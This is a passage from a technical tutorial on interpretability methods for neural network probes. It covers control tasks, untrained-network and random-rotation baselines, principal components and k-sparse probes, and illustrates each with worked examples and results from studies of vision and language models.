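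For photographs, one could use the type of scene instead of position. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of parks, 40 of them with dogs, and 100 of offices, five of them with dogs. Shuffling the dog labels separately within each scene type keeps these rates but breaks the link between the label and the dog. A probe that labels every park photograph "dog" finds 40 of the 45 positives and correctly rejects 95 of the 155 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. If the combination scores 81% on the real labels, recognising parks could account for all but six points of that score. The single unit needs the same test, since it may also respond to features of parks, such as grass.

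### What control tasks miss about context

The scene shuffle works only for surroundings that someone has labelled. The other controls account for context less well. Shuffling labels across all images separates the "dog" label from grass as well as from dogs, so any benefit from grass counts towards the probe's selectivity. A false concept made of real classes keeps some context, since buses appear on streets and pillows on beds. Subtracting its score removes the benefit of grass only if those surroundings help the probe as much as grass does.

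Even a probe trained without any images of the target object could pass this control comfortably. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained such probes, which averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. With shuffled labels, both kinds should score about 50%, so their selectivities would be about 24 and 31 points.

Some of the 74% could come from something other than surroundings. For "dog", the wrongly accepted images used to train these probes could include cats, so a probe could learn to detect fur and muzzles, which dogs have too. The result therefore doesn't show how much comes from grass and how much from features that dogs share with other animals.

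Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a context. They infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely occur alongside the object. The 0.62 average is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both probes learned from the same 50 negative images. If the activations were pure noise and each probe's weights were the average activation for its positive images minus the average for its negatives, sharing the negatives would by itself produce a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Choosing the second probe's positives from images that the first one accepted raises the similarity further.

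Training accuracy doesn't help detect the problem. All 148 ordinary probes perfectly separated their 50 positive and 50 negative training images, as expected with far more activations than images.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of test instead. Hard accuracy measures how well the probe performs on difficult images, segmentation scores measure whether it responds at the object's location, and augmentation robustness measures how well it performs on altered images, such as objects on new backgrounds. They found that probes did better on such tests if they used the object's location in training and treated the object the same way wherever it appeared in the image.

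To apply these tests to a score gap, one has to run them on both the single unit and the combination. For example, suppose that in photographs of grass, the combination finds 90% of dogs and wrongly accepts 30% of dog-free photographs, while the best single unit finds 75% and wrongly accepts 12%. In photographs of beaches, the combination finds 60% of dogs and the unit 62%, and both wrongly accept 10% of dog-free photographs. The combination then finds 15 points more of the dogs on grass but raises 18 points more false alarms there, and it does slightly worse on beaches. It would still have had a clear lead on the original test set if most dogs there were on grass and most dog-free photographs showed no grass.

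## Comparing with untrained networks and rotated units

Instead of changing the labels, as control tasks do, one can change the activations and keep the labels and the probe the same. Repeating the comparison on a network with random weights shows how much of each score can be reached without training the network. Randomly rotating a trained layer's activations shows how large the score gap would be if individual units matched concepts no better than random directions do.

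### The same architecture with random weights

The untrained baseline uses the same architecture with fresh random weights and repeats the unit search, threshold tuning and combination training on the same images. Since this network has learned nothing, the combination's score comes from the images, the architecture and the probe. Activations in an untrained network can be much smaller than in a trained one, so the same penalty on large probe weights restrains the probe more. Dividing all the layer's activations by a single number, chosen to match the trained layer's overall spread, fixes this.

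Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran such a baseline on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update an internal state. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Their tasks included predicting parts of speech and supertags, 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word fits into the structure of its sentence. The table compares the first layer of an untrained LSTM with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup columns give the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

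| Probe's training data | Part of speech: untrained | Trained | Lookup | Supertag: untrained | Trained | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 71.6% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 88.6% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 60.9% | 83.9% | 62.3% |

With all the data, the untrained network comes within 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it falls 20 points behind and does worse than the lookup. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising the tags that went with each combination of words, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. An untrained image network is therefore worth testing with several training set sizes too,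 because the apparent benefit of training can range from almost none to essential depending on the size.

The difference between the trained and untrained scores doesn't measure how much information training added. Zhang and Bowman also tested autoencoders, LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence, which scored lower than the untrained network on both tasks when the probe had all its data. Training can make some information easier to extract and other information harder.

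Differences between layers should also be compared with those in an untrained network. In the untrained LSTM, the first layer scored 93.7% on parts of speech and the second 90.5%, so a layer can score higher just because of its place in the architecture. In the segmentation task of *Net2Vec*, filter combinations outscored single units less often in AlexNet's later layers, and an untrained AlexNet might show some of that decline.

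### Similar scores from different information

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word embeddings but put an LSTM with random weights on top. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from the random LSTM and 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer. Judging by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to have learned nothing about parts of speech.

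In their random-tag control, however, the probe got about 76% of the tags right on the untrained LSTM and about 65% on the trained layer, so selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained LSTM and 31.4 on the trained layer. Individual words are easier to recognise in the untrained activations, and a probe can tag many words correctly just by identifying them. On the trained layer it had less access to word identity and must have relied more on something the network had learned. When an untrained network matches a trained one, the task therefore doesn't require a trained representation, but the probe may rely on different information in each network.

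The embeddings came from ELMo, so this baseline measures only what the trained layers above them add. An image version could keep AlexNet's trained conv1 and conv2 and randomise conv3 to conv5, which would show whether the trained later layers help detect dogs more than a random mixture of edges and colours does. Randomising all five layers would show what training contributes overall.

### Untrained image networks

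Probes can do surprisingly well on untrained image networks, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Zhang and Bowman mention earlier work in which untrained convolutional networks captured low-level image statistics well enough to remove noise from pictures. Colours should be especially easy to detect, since even a random conv1 filter computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue values, and a probe can combine several of these sums to recover the colour.

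Single units that detect objects, however, seem to need training. Zhou and colleagues tracked an AlexNet as it learned to classify scenes. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, although one unit already picked out snowy mountains at step 2,446. An untrained network should therefore have poor single-unit scores for objects and somewhat better combination scores. The gap would be positive even though the network has not encoded objects, either in single units or across many.

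In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes, both trained and randomly initialised. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. In many settings, the usual quality scores did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones.

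### Why rotation leaves the dense probe unchanged

A rotation matrix Q turns a layer's list of activations a into a new list, r = Qa. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the original units, and multiplying by Qᵀ recovers the originals exactly. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b,

(Qw)·(Qa) + b = wᵀQᵀQa + b = w·a + b

‖Qw‖² = wᵀQᵀQw = ‖w‖²

The top line means that every probe on the original units has a counterpart on the rotated units that gives the same output for every image. The bottom line means that the counterpart has the same L2 penalty, which is based on the sum of squared weights. The best probe is therefore the same detector before and after rotation, with or without an L2 penalty, so its held-out score is also the same.

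A single coordinate has no such guarantee. Suppose one unit reads 1 for dogs and another reads 1 for cars, each is 0 otherwise, and dogs and cars each appear in half the images, independently. The dog unit is right 100% of the time. Turning the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (dog + car) / √2 and r₂ = (car − dog) / √2.

The new r₁ has the same value for a dog alone as for a car alone, and r₂ has the same value for an empty image as for an image with both. The best threshold on either unit detects dogs with only 75% accuracy. A probe can still subtract r₂ from r₁ to recover the dog unit and score 100%. The gap between the probe and the best single unit has grown from 0 to 25 points, though the layer contains the same information.

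Rotation can also make a concept easier to detect from a single coordinate. If a layer encodes dogs as the sum of two units, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees produces one coordinate that detects dogs by itself. The dense probe's score is the same before and after rotation, so it can't show whether the original units are special.

Let C be the combination score, U the best unit's score and U_rot the score of the best rotated coordinate. The gap in the rotated basis minus the gap in the original one is

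(C − U_rot) − (C − U) = U − U_rot.

The combination's score cancels out of the comparison, so this baseline tests only the single units. If U is well above U_rot, training has lined up at least one unit with the concept, even if the combination scores higher. For a layer of 256 units, the test uses about 20 random rotations, each applied to the 256 activations at every image position. All the rotated coordinates should be searched as thoroughly as the original units, with a tuned threshold and direction for each.

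The equality also holds for a probe on averaged activation maps, because the order of averaging and rotating doesn't matter. It fails for a probe on the maximum of each map, which Agrawal and colleagues used in their study of 20 classes. The equality also fails when each unit is divided by its standard deviation, unless this is done before rotating and the rotated coordinates are not rescaled.

### What to expect from 256 random directions

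A probe's weights define a direction in the layer's activation space. The cosine between this direction and a coordinate axis is 1 if the two line up and 0 if they are at right angles. For a random direction in 256 dimensions, the cosines vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625. The largest of the 256 cosines, ignoring sign, is typically about three times that, or about 0.19. The 256 squared cosines sum to 1, so even the best-aligned coordinate typically accounts for less than 4% of the total.

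To see how this affects accuracy, suppose the four noisy dog units from the earlier redundancy example belong to a layer of 256 units, all equally noisy. The table compares this case with cases where the same total signal is in one unit, 16 units or all 256. In every case, there are enough training images to find the best weights.

| Where the signal is | Largest cosine | Best single coordinate | Dense probe | Gap |
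|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Four units equally | 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 14 points |
| 16 units equally | 0.25 | 69% | 98% | 29 points |
| All 256 units equally | 0.06 | 55% | 98% | 43 points |
| Any of these, after a random rotation | about 0.19 | about 65% | 98% | about 33 points |

A gap of 14 points would therefore be well below what random directions produce. A concept with that gap is spread over several units but is still far more concentrated than chance would make it. A concept spread evenly over about 28 units would have a largest cosine of 0.19, about the same as a random direction. The rotation baseline therefore can't be used to distinguish a concept that the network encodes in 28 particular units from one that has no relation to the units.

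Real layers don't have equal noise in every direction, so the accuracies in the table are only a guide. If a few directions have most of the variation, nearly every rotated coordinate picks up some of it, which can hide the concept more thoroughly than you would expect from the cosine. Measuring U_rot is therefore safer than calculating it.

In an untrained network, the original units can already be random directions. If the weights come from a normal distribution, rotating a layer's outputs before negative values are set to zero is equivalent to drawing a new set of random weights. U and U_rot should therefore be equal on average, apart from the effect of setting negative values to zero. A clear difference points to a mistake, such as searching the original units more thoroughly than the rotated ones.

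### Thresholds and L1 penalties

The segmentation probe in *Net2Vec* doesn't have the invariance, because it receives only whether each unit exceeds its threshold. In the dog and car example, suppose r₁ exceeds a high threshold only when an image contains both a dog and a car, and r₂ exceeds its threshold only when an image contains a car but no dog. A dog alone and an empty image then both produce two zeros, so the probe can't distinguish them with any choice of weights. With the original units, a threshold of 0.5 on each would have kept all the information. One therefore has to retrain this combination after a rotation, and C no longer cancels when comparing the gaps. Applying the threshold to the weighted sum instead, as in a probe on raw activations, avoids the problem.

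An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, also depends on the coordinates. A detector with a weight of 1 on a single unit has an L1 penalty of 1. After a random rotation in 256 dimensions, the same detector needs small weights on nearly all the coordinates, and their absolute sizes add up to about 13. Its L2 penalty is still 1. Training with L1 therefore favours detectors that use few of the coordinates they are given, and a probe trained this way should lose accuracy under rotation if a few units encode the concept.

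### The rotation test in *Network Dissection*

Bau and colleagues used rotation to test an earlier claim that individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations. If so, rotating the coordinates should change which concepts have a detector but not how many do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes and scored the new coordinates on Broden. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation.

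The rotation lost no information, since the rest of the network could undo it with Qᵀ. Zhou and colleagues checked that a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy, then retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors each time, and the scene network lost more because it had more to begin with.

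This is good evidence that AlexNet's units are special, but the 80% probably overstates the difference. The method uses only a coordinate's highest values. A random coordinate is as likely to point away from a concept as towards it, and the method misses the ones that point away. It also counts each concept once, so the number drops if many rotated coordinates match the same few concepts. A fifth of the original number remained after rotation, so an IoU above 0.04 is not by itself a sign that the network has a unit dedicated to a concept.

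Looking only at the top-activating images would have missed part of the effect. For the concept "heads," the images that most strongly activated the best rotated coordinate looked highly consistent, but that coordinate's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

How closely units line up with concepts also depends on the architecture. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its own coordinates as it learns. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, raised the share of easily interpreted units in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model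 size and training data. Two networks could therefore hold equally good information about dogs but have very different gaps between their combination and single-unit scores.

### Random directions in a language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, addresses the same debate about language models. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it sorted the occasions on which each one fires into "modes", according to how the neuron interacts with other parts of the network. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This analysis includes random-direction baselines.

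The claim that neurons are a natural unit of analysis depends on comparing them with random directions. A random direction mixes many neurons, so it should have many modes if each neuron has its own function. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the small number would come from the activations or the method that sorts them, and neurons would have no special status.

Other results in the study use a different baseline. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but not that neurons are better than other directions, because some mixtures of neurons might also be easy to describe. The equivalent mistake with a score gap would be to treat a dog unit's 85% accuracy as proof that the units are special, without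 checking how accurate the best of 256 random directions is.

### Principal components as an alternative to units

Random rotations show whether units are better than arbitrary directions, but not whether they are the best directions available. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's units with the principal components of its activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

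They measured completeness, meaning how fully a set of directions accounts for what a layer does, in two ways:

- *Explained variance* is the share of the activations' total variation that the directions capture. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, reaching 80% took 42 components or 2,782 units.
- *Cumulative ablation* removes directions one after another, from the highest variance down, and tracks the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components did more damage than removing the top units.

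To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two rows of image patches for each direction. One row was sorted from low to high values along the direction, and the other had the same patches in shuffled order. In every layer, people picked out the sorted row more often, on average, for components than for units. The difference was largest in conv2 and the first two fully connected layers.

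These comparisons match the number of directions but not the freedom to choose them, because principal components are fitted to the activations and units are fixed in advance. By definition, no other 42 directions at right angles to one another can explain more variance in the data used to fit them, so the components were bound to do at least as well as units on that measure. The size of the difference is still informative. A random rotation would spread the variance fairly evenly, and explaining 80% of it would then take roughly 3,000 of the 4,096 coordinates. With the original units it takes 2,782, which is not much fewer, so on this measure units look rather like random directions.

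The ablation and the user study are fairer comparisons, because the fitting didn't use the network's accuracy or people's judgements. But removing a high-variance direction changes the activations more, so some of the extra drop in accuracy may come from the size of the change. The user study tests whether people can see a smooth progression along a direction, not whether the direction detects a labelled concept.

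This doesn't contradict *Network Dissection*, because units can match labelled concepts much better than random directions do and still do worse than directions chosen for the purpose. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found something similar in experiments with 481 people on ResNet50 and VGG16. They used dictionary learning, which fits a new set of directions to a layer's activations. People were better at recognising what a direction's top images had in common, and at spotting it in new images, when the direction came from a dictionary than when it was a unit. The advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50's representations were less aligned with its units than VGG16's were with its own, so comparing only units hid that ResNet50 was the more interpretable network.

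Principal components can serve as another baseline for the score gap. The full set of components is a rotation of the units, once the probe's constant has absorbed the shift in the average, so a dense probe on raw activations scores the same on all 256 components as on all 256 units. The best single component, however, may score differently from the best unit. Choosing a component allows no more freedom to fit the concept labels than choosing a unit, because finding the components takes no labels and picking one out of 256 takes 8 bits in either case. If the best unit detects dogs at 80%, the combination at 96% and one component at 95%, then that component closes most of the gap without any weights fitted to dog labels. "Dog" would be one of the main ways in which the layer's activations vary, along a direction that doesn't line up with a unit. A low score for every component would be harder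 to interpret, since a network may encode a rare concept such as "zebra" clearly in a direction with very little variance.

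## Limiting how many units the probe may use

The comparisons so far set one unit against a whole layer, but a probe can also use any number in between. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may put non-zero weight on at most k units. On a layer of 256 units, its score is the single-unit score when k = 1 and the dense probe's combination score when k = 256. A curve of score against k therefore spans the gap between these two scores.

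In *Net2Vec*, the curves peaked or plateaued anywhere from 8 to 128 units. The k at which a curve flattens doesn't show how many units encode the concept, because the curve can flatten late even when every unit encodes the concept by itself, or early even when none does.

### Drawing the curve

1. Fix the values of k in advance, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole layer.
2. For each k, choose the units on the training images alone.
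3. Fit a new weight for each chosen unit and a new constant, instead of keeping the dense probe's weights.
4. Set the penalty on large weights with validation images, then score the probe on test images.
5. Repeat everything on several random splits, and plot the average and the spread.

Two reference curves make the result easier to interpret. One uses k units drawn at random, which shows how much of the score any k units would give. The other uses the best k coordinates after a random rotation of the layer. Suppose ten of a layer's 256 units each average 1 higher on photographs of dogs, and all 256 have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best single unit is right 69% of the time and the best rotated coordinate about 62%, a difference a small test set could easily hide. At k = 8 the figures are 92% and about 75%. With all 256 units or coordinates, both are 94%, because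 rotation doesn't change the dense probe.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained k-sparse probes for more than 100 features of text, in ten categories, on seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. On average, representations were sparser in larger models, with fewer neurons carrying each feature, but the pattern varied between features. Part of the average trend could come from the search for neurons, because a larger model has more to choose from, and the best few from a larger pool will tend to score higher even if the model encodes features in the same way. Drawing the rotated curve for each model would show how much of the trend comes from the search.

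### Choosing the k units

A layer has too many sets of units to try them all. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Researchers mostly use shortcuts, and each shortcut favours certain units.

The simplest way to choose k units is to train a dense probe, keep the k units with the largest weights, and refit. This has the same biases as choosing a single unit by its weight. Units that nearly duplicate each other rank too low, while units with small activations and units that only correct for other units rank too high.

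An L1 penalty on the dense probe sets many weights to exactly zero, so part of the unit selection happens during training. If two identical units need a total weight of 2, the L1 penalty is 2 whether one unit has all of it or each has half, so which unit keeps its weight depends on accidents of training. The elastic net adds an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 if one unit has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so the elastic net keeps both. The L1 penalty is therefore better for finding a small sufficient set, and the elastic net is better for listing all the units that carry the concept.

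Ranking units by difference in class means needs no probe. It subtracts each unit's average activation on images without the concept from its average on images with it, then keeps the k units with the largest differences, ignoring sign. This favours units with large activations, whereas ranking by weight favours units with small ones. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation corrects both biases. Ranking by difference in means also scores each unit separately. If a layer has ten near-identical units that detect the concept well and one weaker unit that would correct their shared mistakes, all ten rank above the weaker unit.

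Greedy search starts with the best single unit, then repeatedly adds whichever unit improves the probe most. Choosing eight of 256 units this way requires fitting 2,020 probes. The method avoids adding units that duplicate those already chosen, but it never removes a unit once added and can miss units that are useful only together.

Exact optimisation finds the best subset without trying them all, by ruling out whole groups of subsets that provably can't beat the best one found so far. This removes the bias of the shortcuts, but the subset is only guaranteed to be the best on the training images. With 410 trillion possible sets of eight units and 50 photographs of zebras, chance will have a large influence on which set scores highest.

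A small example shows how much the method of choosing units can matter. Half the test images show dogs, a quarter sheep and a quarter cars. Units A and B are the pair from the earlier joint-coding example, with A firing on dogs and sheep and B on dogs and cars. Unit C is a noisy dog detector that is right on 80% of the images of each kind. A and B are each right on 75%, but only dogs make both fire, so together they classify every image correctly. Greedy search starts with C, adds A or B, and reaches only 85% at k = 2. Ranking by the difference in class means picks the same pair, since the difference is 0.6 for C and 0.5 for A and B. Exact search picks A and B and reaches 100%, as does ranking by the weights of a well-trained dense probe, since C adds nothing once A and B are included. The accuracy curve therefore flattens at two units with the last two methods and at three with the first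 two, although the layer is the same.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared ranking by L1 weights with ranking by class means, which they describe as the two best-performing methods from Gurnee and colleagues. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and controlled how often two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, L1 selection did better when k was small, but class means generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten units. L1 selection probably did better at small k because, when positive sentences are mostly about science, features for science also have a large difference in means between positive and other sentences, and at k = 2 one such feature takes one of the two places. The same problem arises in images when sheep usually appear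 on grass. The comparison used features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than raw neurons, so class means may overtake L1 selection at a different k for the filters of a vision network.

### Ten copies, ten breeds and one conjunction

Three imaginary layers show why the position of the plateau is a poor guide. In each, half the test images show dogs, and there are enough training images to find the best units and weights.

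In the copies layer, ten units each average 1 higher on dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, as in the rotation example. Averaging k of them divides the noise by √k, so the accuracy is

Φ(√k / 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. In the breeds layer, ten noiseless units each detect one of ten equally common breeds and nothing else. In the conjunction layer, "dog" exists only as the overlap of units A and B from the previous example, and the other images again show sheep and cars in equal numbers.

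| Units allowed | Ten copies | Ten breeds | Conjunction of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 55% | 75% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 84% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Each unit in the copies layer encodes "dog" in full but noisily. Because the layer's curve climbs all the way to ten units, a reader looking for distributed encoding would probably pick it as the best example. The breeds curve also climbs to ten, and no unit in that layer covers more than a tenth of the dogs. The conjunction layer has the highest single-unit score and the earliest plateau, but it is the only layer in which the concept depends on two particular units firing together.

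An early plateau is no easier to interpret. Copies may share some of their noise, for instance because dark photographs weaken all of them. If the noise of any two copies has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k copies is

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

With ρ = 0.3, four copies reach 77%, ten reach 79%, and infinitely many would reach only 82%. Extra copies soon add little because their errors are correlated.

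Correlations between units can help separate the cases, but not if they are computed over all images. If dogs, sheep and cars each appear in 5% of the images and never together, units A and B have a correlation of 0.44 because both fire on dogs, while two of the noisy copies have a correlation of only 0.05. Using high correlation to identify copies would therefore pick out A and B and miss the actual copies.

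It is better to compute the correlation separately for images with the concept and images without it. Copies with independent noise have a correlation of about zero in both groups, and copies that share noise have a positive one. Units that divide the concept between them have a negative correlation in one of the groups. Two breed units have a correlation of −0.11 among dogs, because a dog that activates one never activates the other. A and B have a correlation of −1 among the test set's sheep and cars. In an ordinary collection, most images without dogs would activate neither A nor B, so the correlation would be close to zero. The check therefore needs images that nearly show the concept.

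Tests on subsets are more robust. One can repeatedly retrain the probe on five units drawn at random from the ten top-ranked units. Every draw scores 87% with copies and 75% with breeds. In the conjunction layer, the top ten are A, B and eight useless units, so 22% of draws include both A and B and score 100%, 56% include one of them and score 75%, and 22% include neither and score 50%. A wide spread in scores between draws suggests that particular units matter.

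To distinguish copies from breeds, one can split the ten units in half, train a probe on each half, and see which dogs each probe finds. With copies, each probe finds 87% of the dogs, and 75% of the dogs are found by both. With breeds, each probe finds 50% of the dogs, with no overlap. Real layers will mix these cases, so the results will be less clean. None of the tests can show whether the network itself combines the units, because the imaginary zebra probe would behave much like the conjunction.

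### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by testing the top k units with the same probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov object that a high score can then come from either a good choice of units or a good probe. They tested every ranking with more than one probe to separate the two.

They used M-BERT, a language model trained on many languages, and predicted grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender from its neurons. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave 156 configurations, since not every language has every attribute. Each layer has 768 neurons. They compared three ways of ranking them:

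- *Linear* sorts neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- *Gaussian* is a greedy search with a probe that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, one round of training is enough to work out the probe for any subset.
- *Probeless* sorts neurons by the difference in class means.

They also reversed each ranking, so the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. They used all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

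In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. The rest showed one of two odd patterns. In some, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own best ranking. In others, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own ranking. A study that tested each ranking only with its own probe would have credited the winning probe's ranking with finding the important neurons, although that probe would have won even with neurons chosen at random.

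The Gaussian probe's advantage came partly from memorising. The linear probe had higher selectivity in all configurations once the probes used enough neurons. The Gaussian probe did better in most part-of-speech configurations, and memorising helps most with part of speech because words such as pronouns form a short fixed list. Where the linear probe did better, few or none of the informative neurons had values that followed a bell curve, so the Gaussian probe modelled them badly and sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Filters in vision networks often output zero at most positions, so a probe that assumes a bell curve is risky there too.

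With the probe held fixed, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but worse for larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search finds the first few neurons well but misses more good combinations as the set grows, and that the method skips useful neurons whose values don't fit a bell curve.

The same cross-check works for image concepts. The following accuracies at k = 8 are invented.

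| Probe | Ranked by weight | Ranked by class means | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| One hidden layer | 88% | 91% | 82% |

The larger probe with class means scores 91%, 11 points more than the linear probe with its own ranking (80%). Comparing within a row shows that the ranking accounts for only 3 or 4 of those points. The rest comes from the larger probe, which reaches 82% with random units.

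Different rankings may also pick different units. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from their three methods. Random selections would have about 1.7 neurons common to all three, and the actual overlap was larger in every configuration. Still, if a layer has thirty interchangeable dog units, three good methods can return quite different lists of ten.

### Fewer units, less memorising

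Limiting k also limits what the probe can learn by itself. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured this with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which assign random labels to words. They trained an elastic-net probe on all layers of a language model at once, ranked the neurons by weight, and retrained on the top 1%, 2% and so on until accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. They then measured selectivity for the full and reduced probes.

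The table gives their results for BERT, which has 9,984 neurons across its layers.

| Task | Neurons kept | Accuracy: all neurons | Accuracy: kept neurons | Selectivity: all neurons | Selectivity: kept neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 16.3 | 29.2 |
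| Supertags | 1,500 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 7.3 | 15.1 |

For parts of speech, dropping 96% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the real labels by 0.2 points. On the random labels, accuracy fell by about 17 points, from 82% to 64%. The dense probe evidently had a lot of capacity that the real task didn't need. But the comparison somewhat favors the real labels, because Durrani and colleagues chose the 400 neurons for parts of speech. Choosing a separate 400 for the random labels would have raised the control score and lowered the selectivity.

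The number of neurons kept depends heavily on the half-point threshold. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points instead, the number kept for supertags fell from 1,500 to 698 in BERT. In T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, it fell from 2,365 to 716, or from a third of the network to a tenth. The number of units a concept "needs" therefore means little without the threshold. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against number of neurons avoids this problem.

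They also found signs of redundancy. In one test, they zeroed all but a fifth of BERT's neurons without retraining the probe. The probe's accuracy on parts of speech was 90% with the top fifth of neurons and 28% with a random fifth. On supertags, it was 75% and 71%, respectively. If a few particular neurons encoded supertags jointly, a random fifth would usually lack some of them, and the probe would do much worse. They conclude that information for complex tasks is spread more widely and redundantly. In their abstract, they describe BERT's neurons as "more distributed and coupled", which a reader could easily mistake for joint encoding.

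### Learned features in place of units

A k-sparse probe can also run on coordinates learned from the activations, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. These features are meant to give each concept its own coordinate, so a probe should need fewer of them. Mueller and colleagues found that for most of their autoencoders the curve began to flatten at about ten features, while raw neurons needed more. They read this as one concept splitting across several features. Noisy copies would produce the same curve, so confirming the splitting would take a subset test. For one type of autoencoder, the curve had still not levelled off at 50 features.

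A probe can need fewer features without scoring higher. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for language models, such as recognising front-page headlines. They ranked autoencoder features by the difference between their class means and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. The probe did better when they allowed more features. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with these probes among the options and once without. They chose the autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also gave no average benefit when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

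A smaller k did help in some tests on changed data. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", one of the top eight features responded to living rooms and another to objects from scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the first, which raised the AUROC by 0.024 on text whose language they had altered. The gain was 0.052 on a second task, but a third seemed to need all eight features. Extra features can evidently add accidental associations as well as information, just as extra filters can make a sheep detector respond to grass.

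*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) ran the same 113 tasks on neurons and on transcoders. A transcoder is trained to replace one layer of a language model's neurons. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. With one unit (k = 1), neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight models. The average AUROC was 0.856 against 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B, the closest case, and 0.851 against 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B, the widest. The lead shrinks as k grows. A second comparison picked the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates both sets of scores. There, Gemma 3 4B's neurons led by 0.028 with one unit and by 0.012 with 16.

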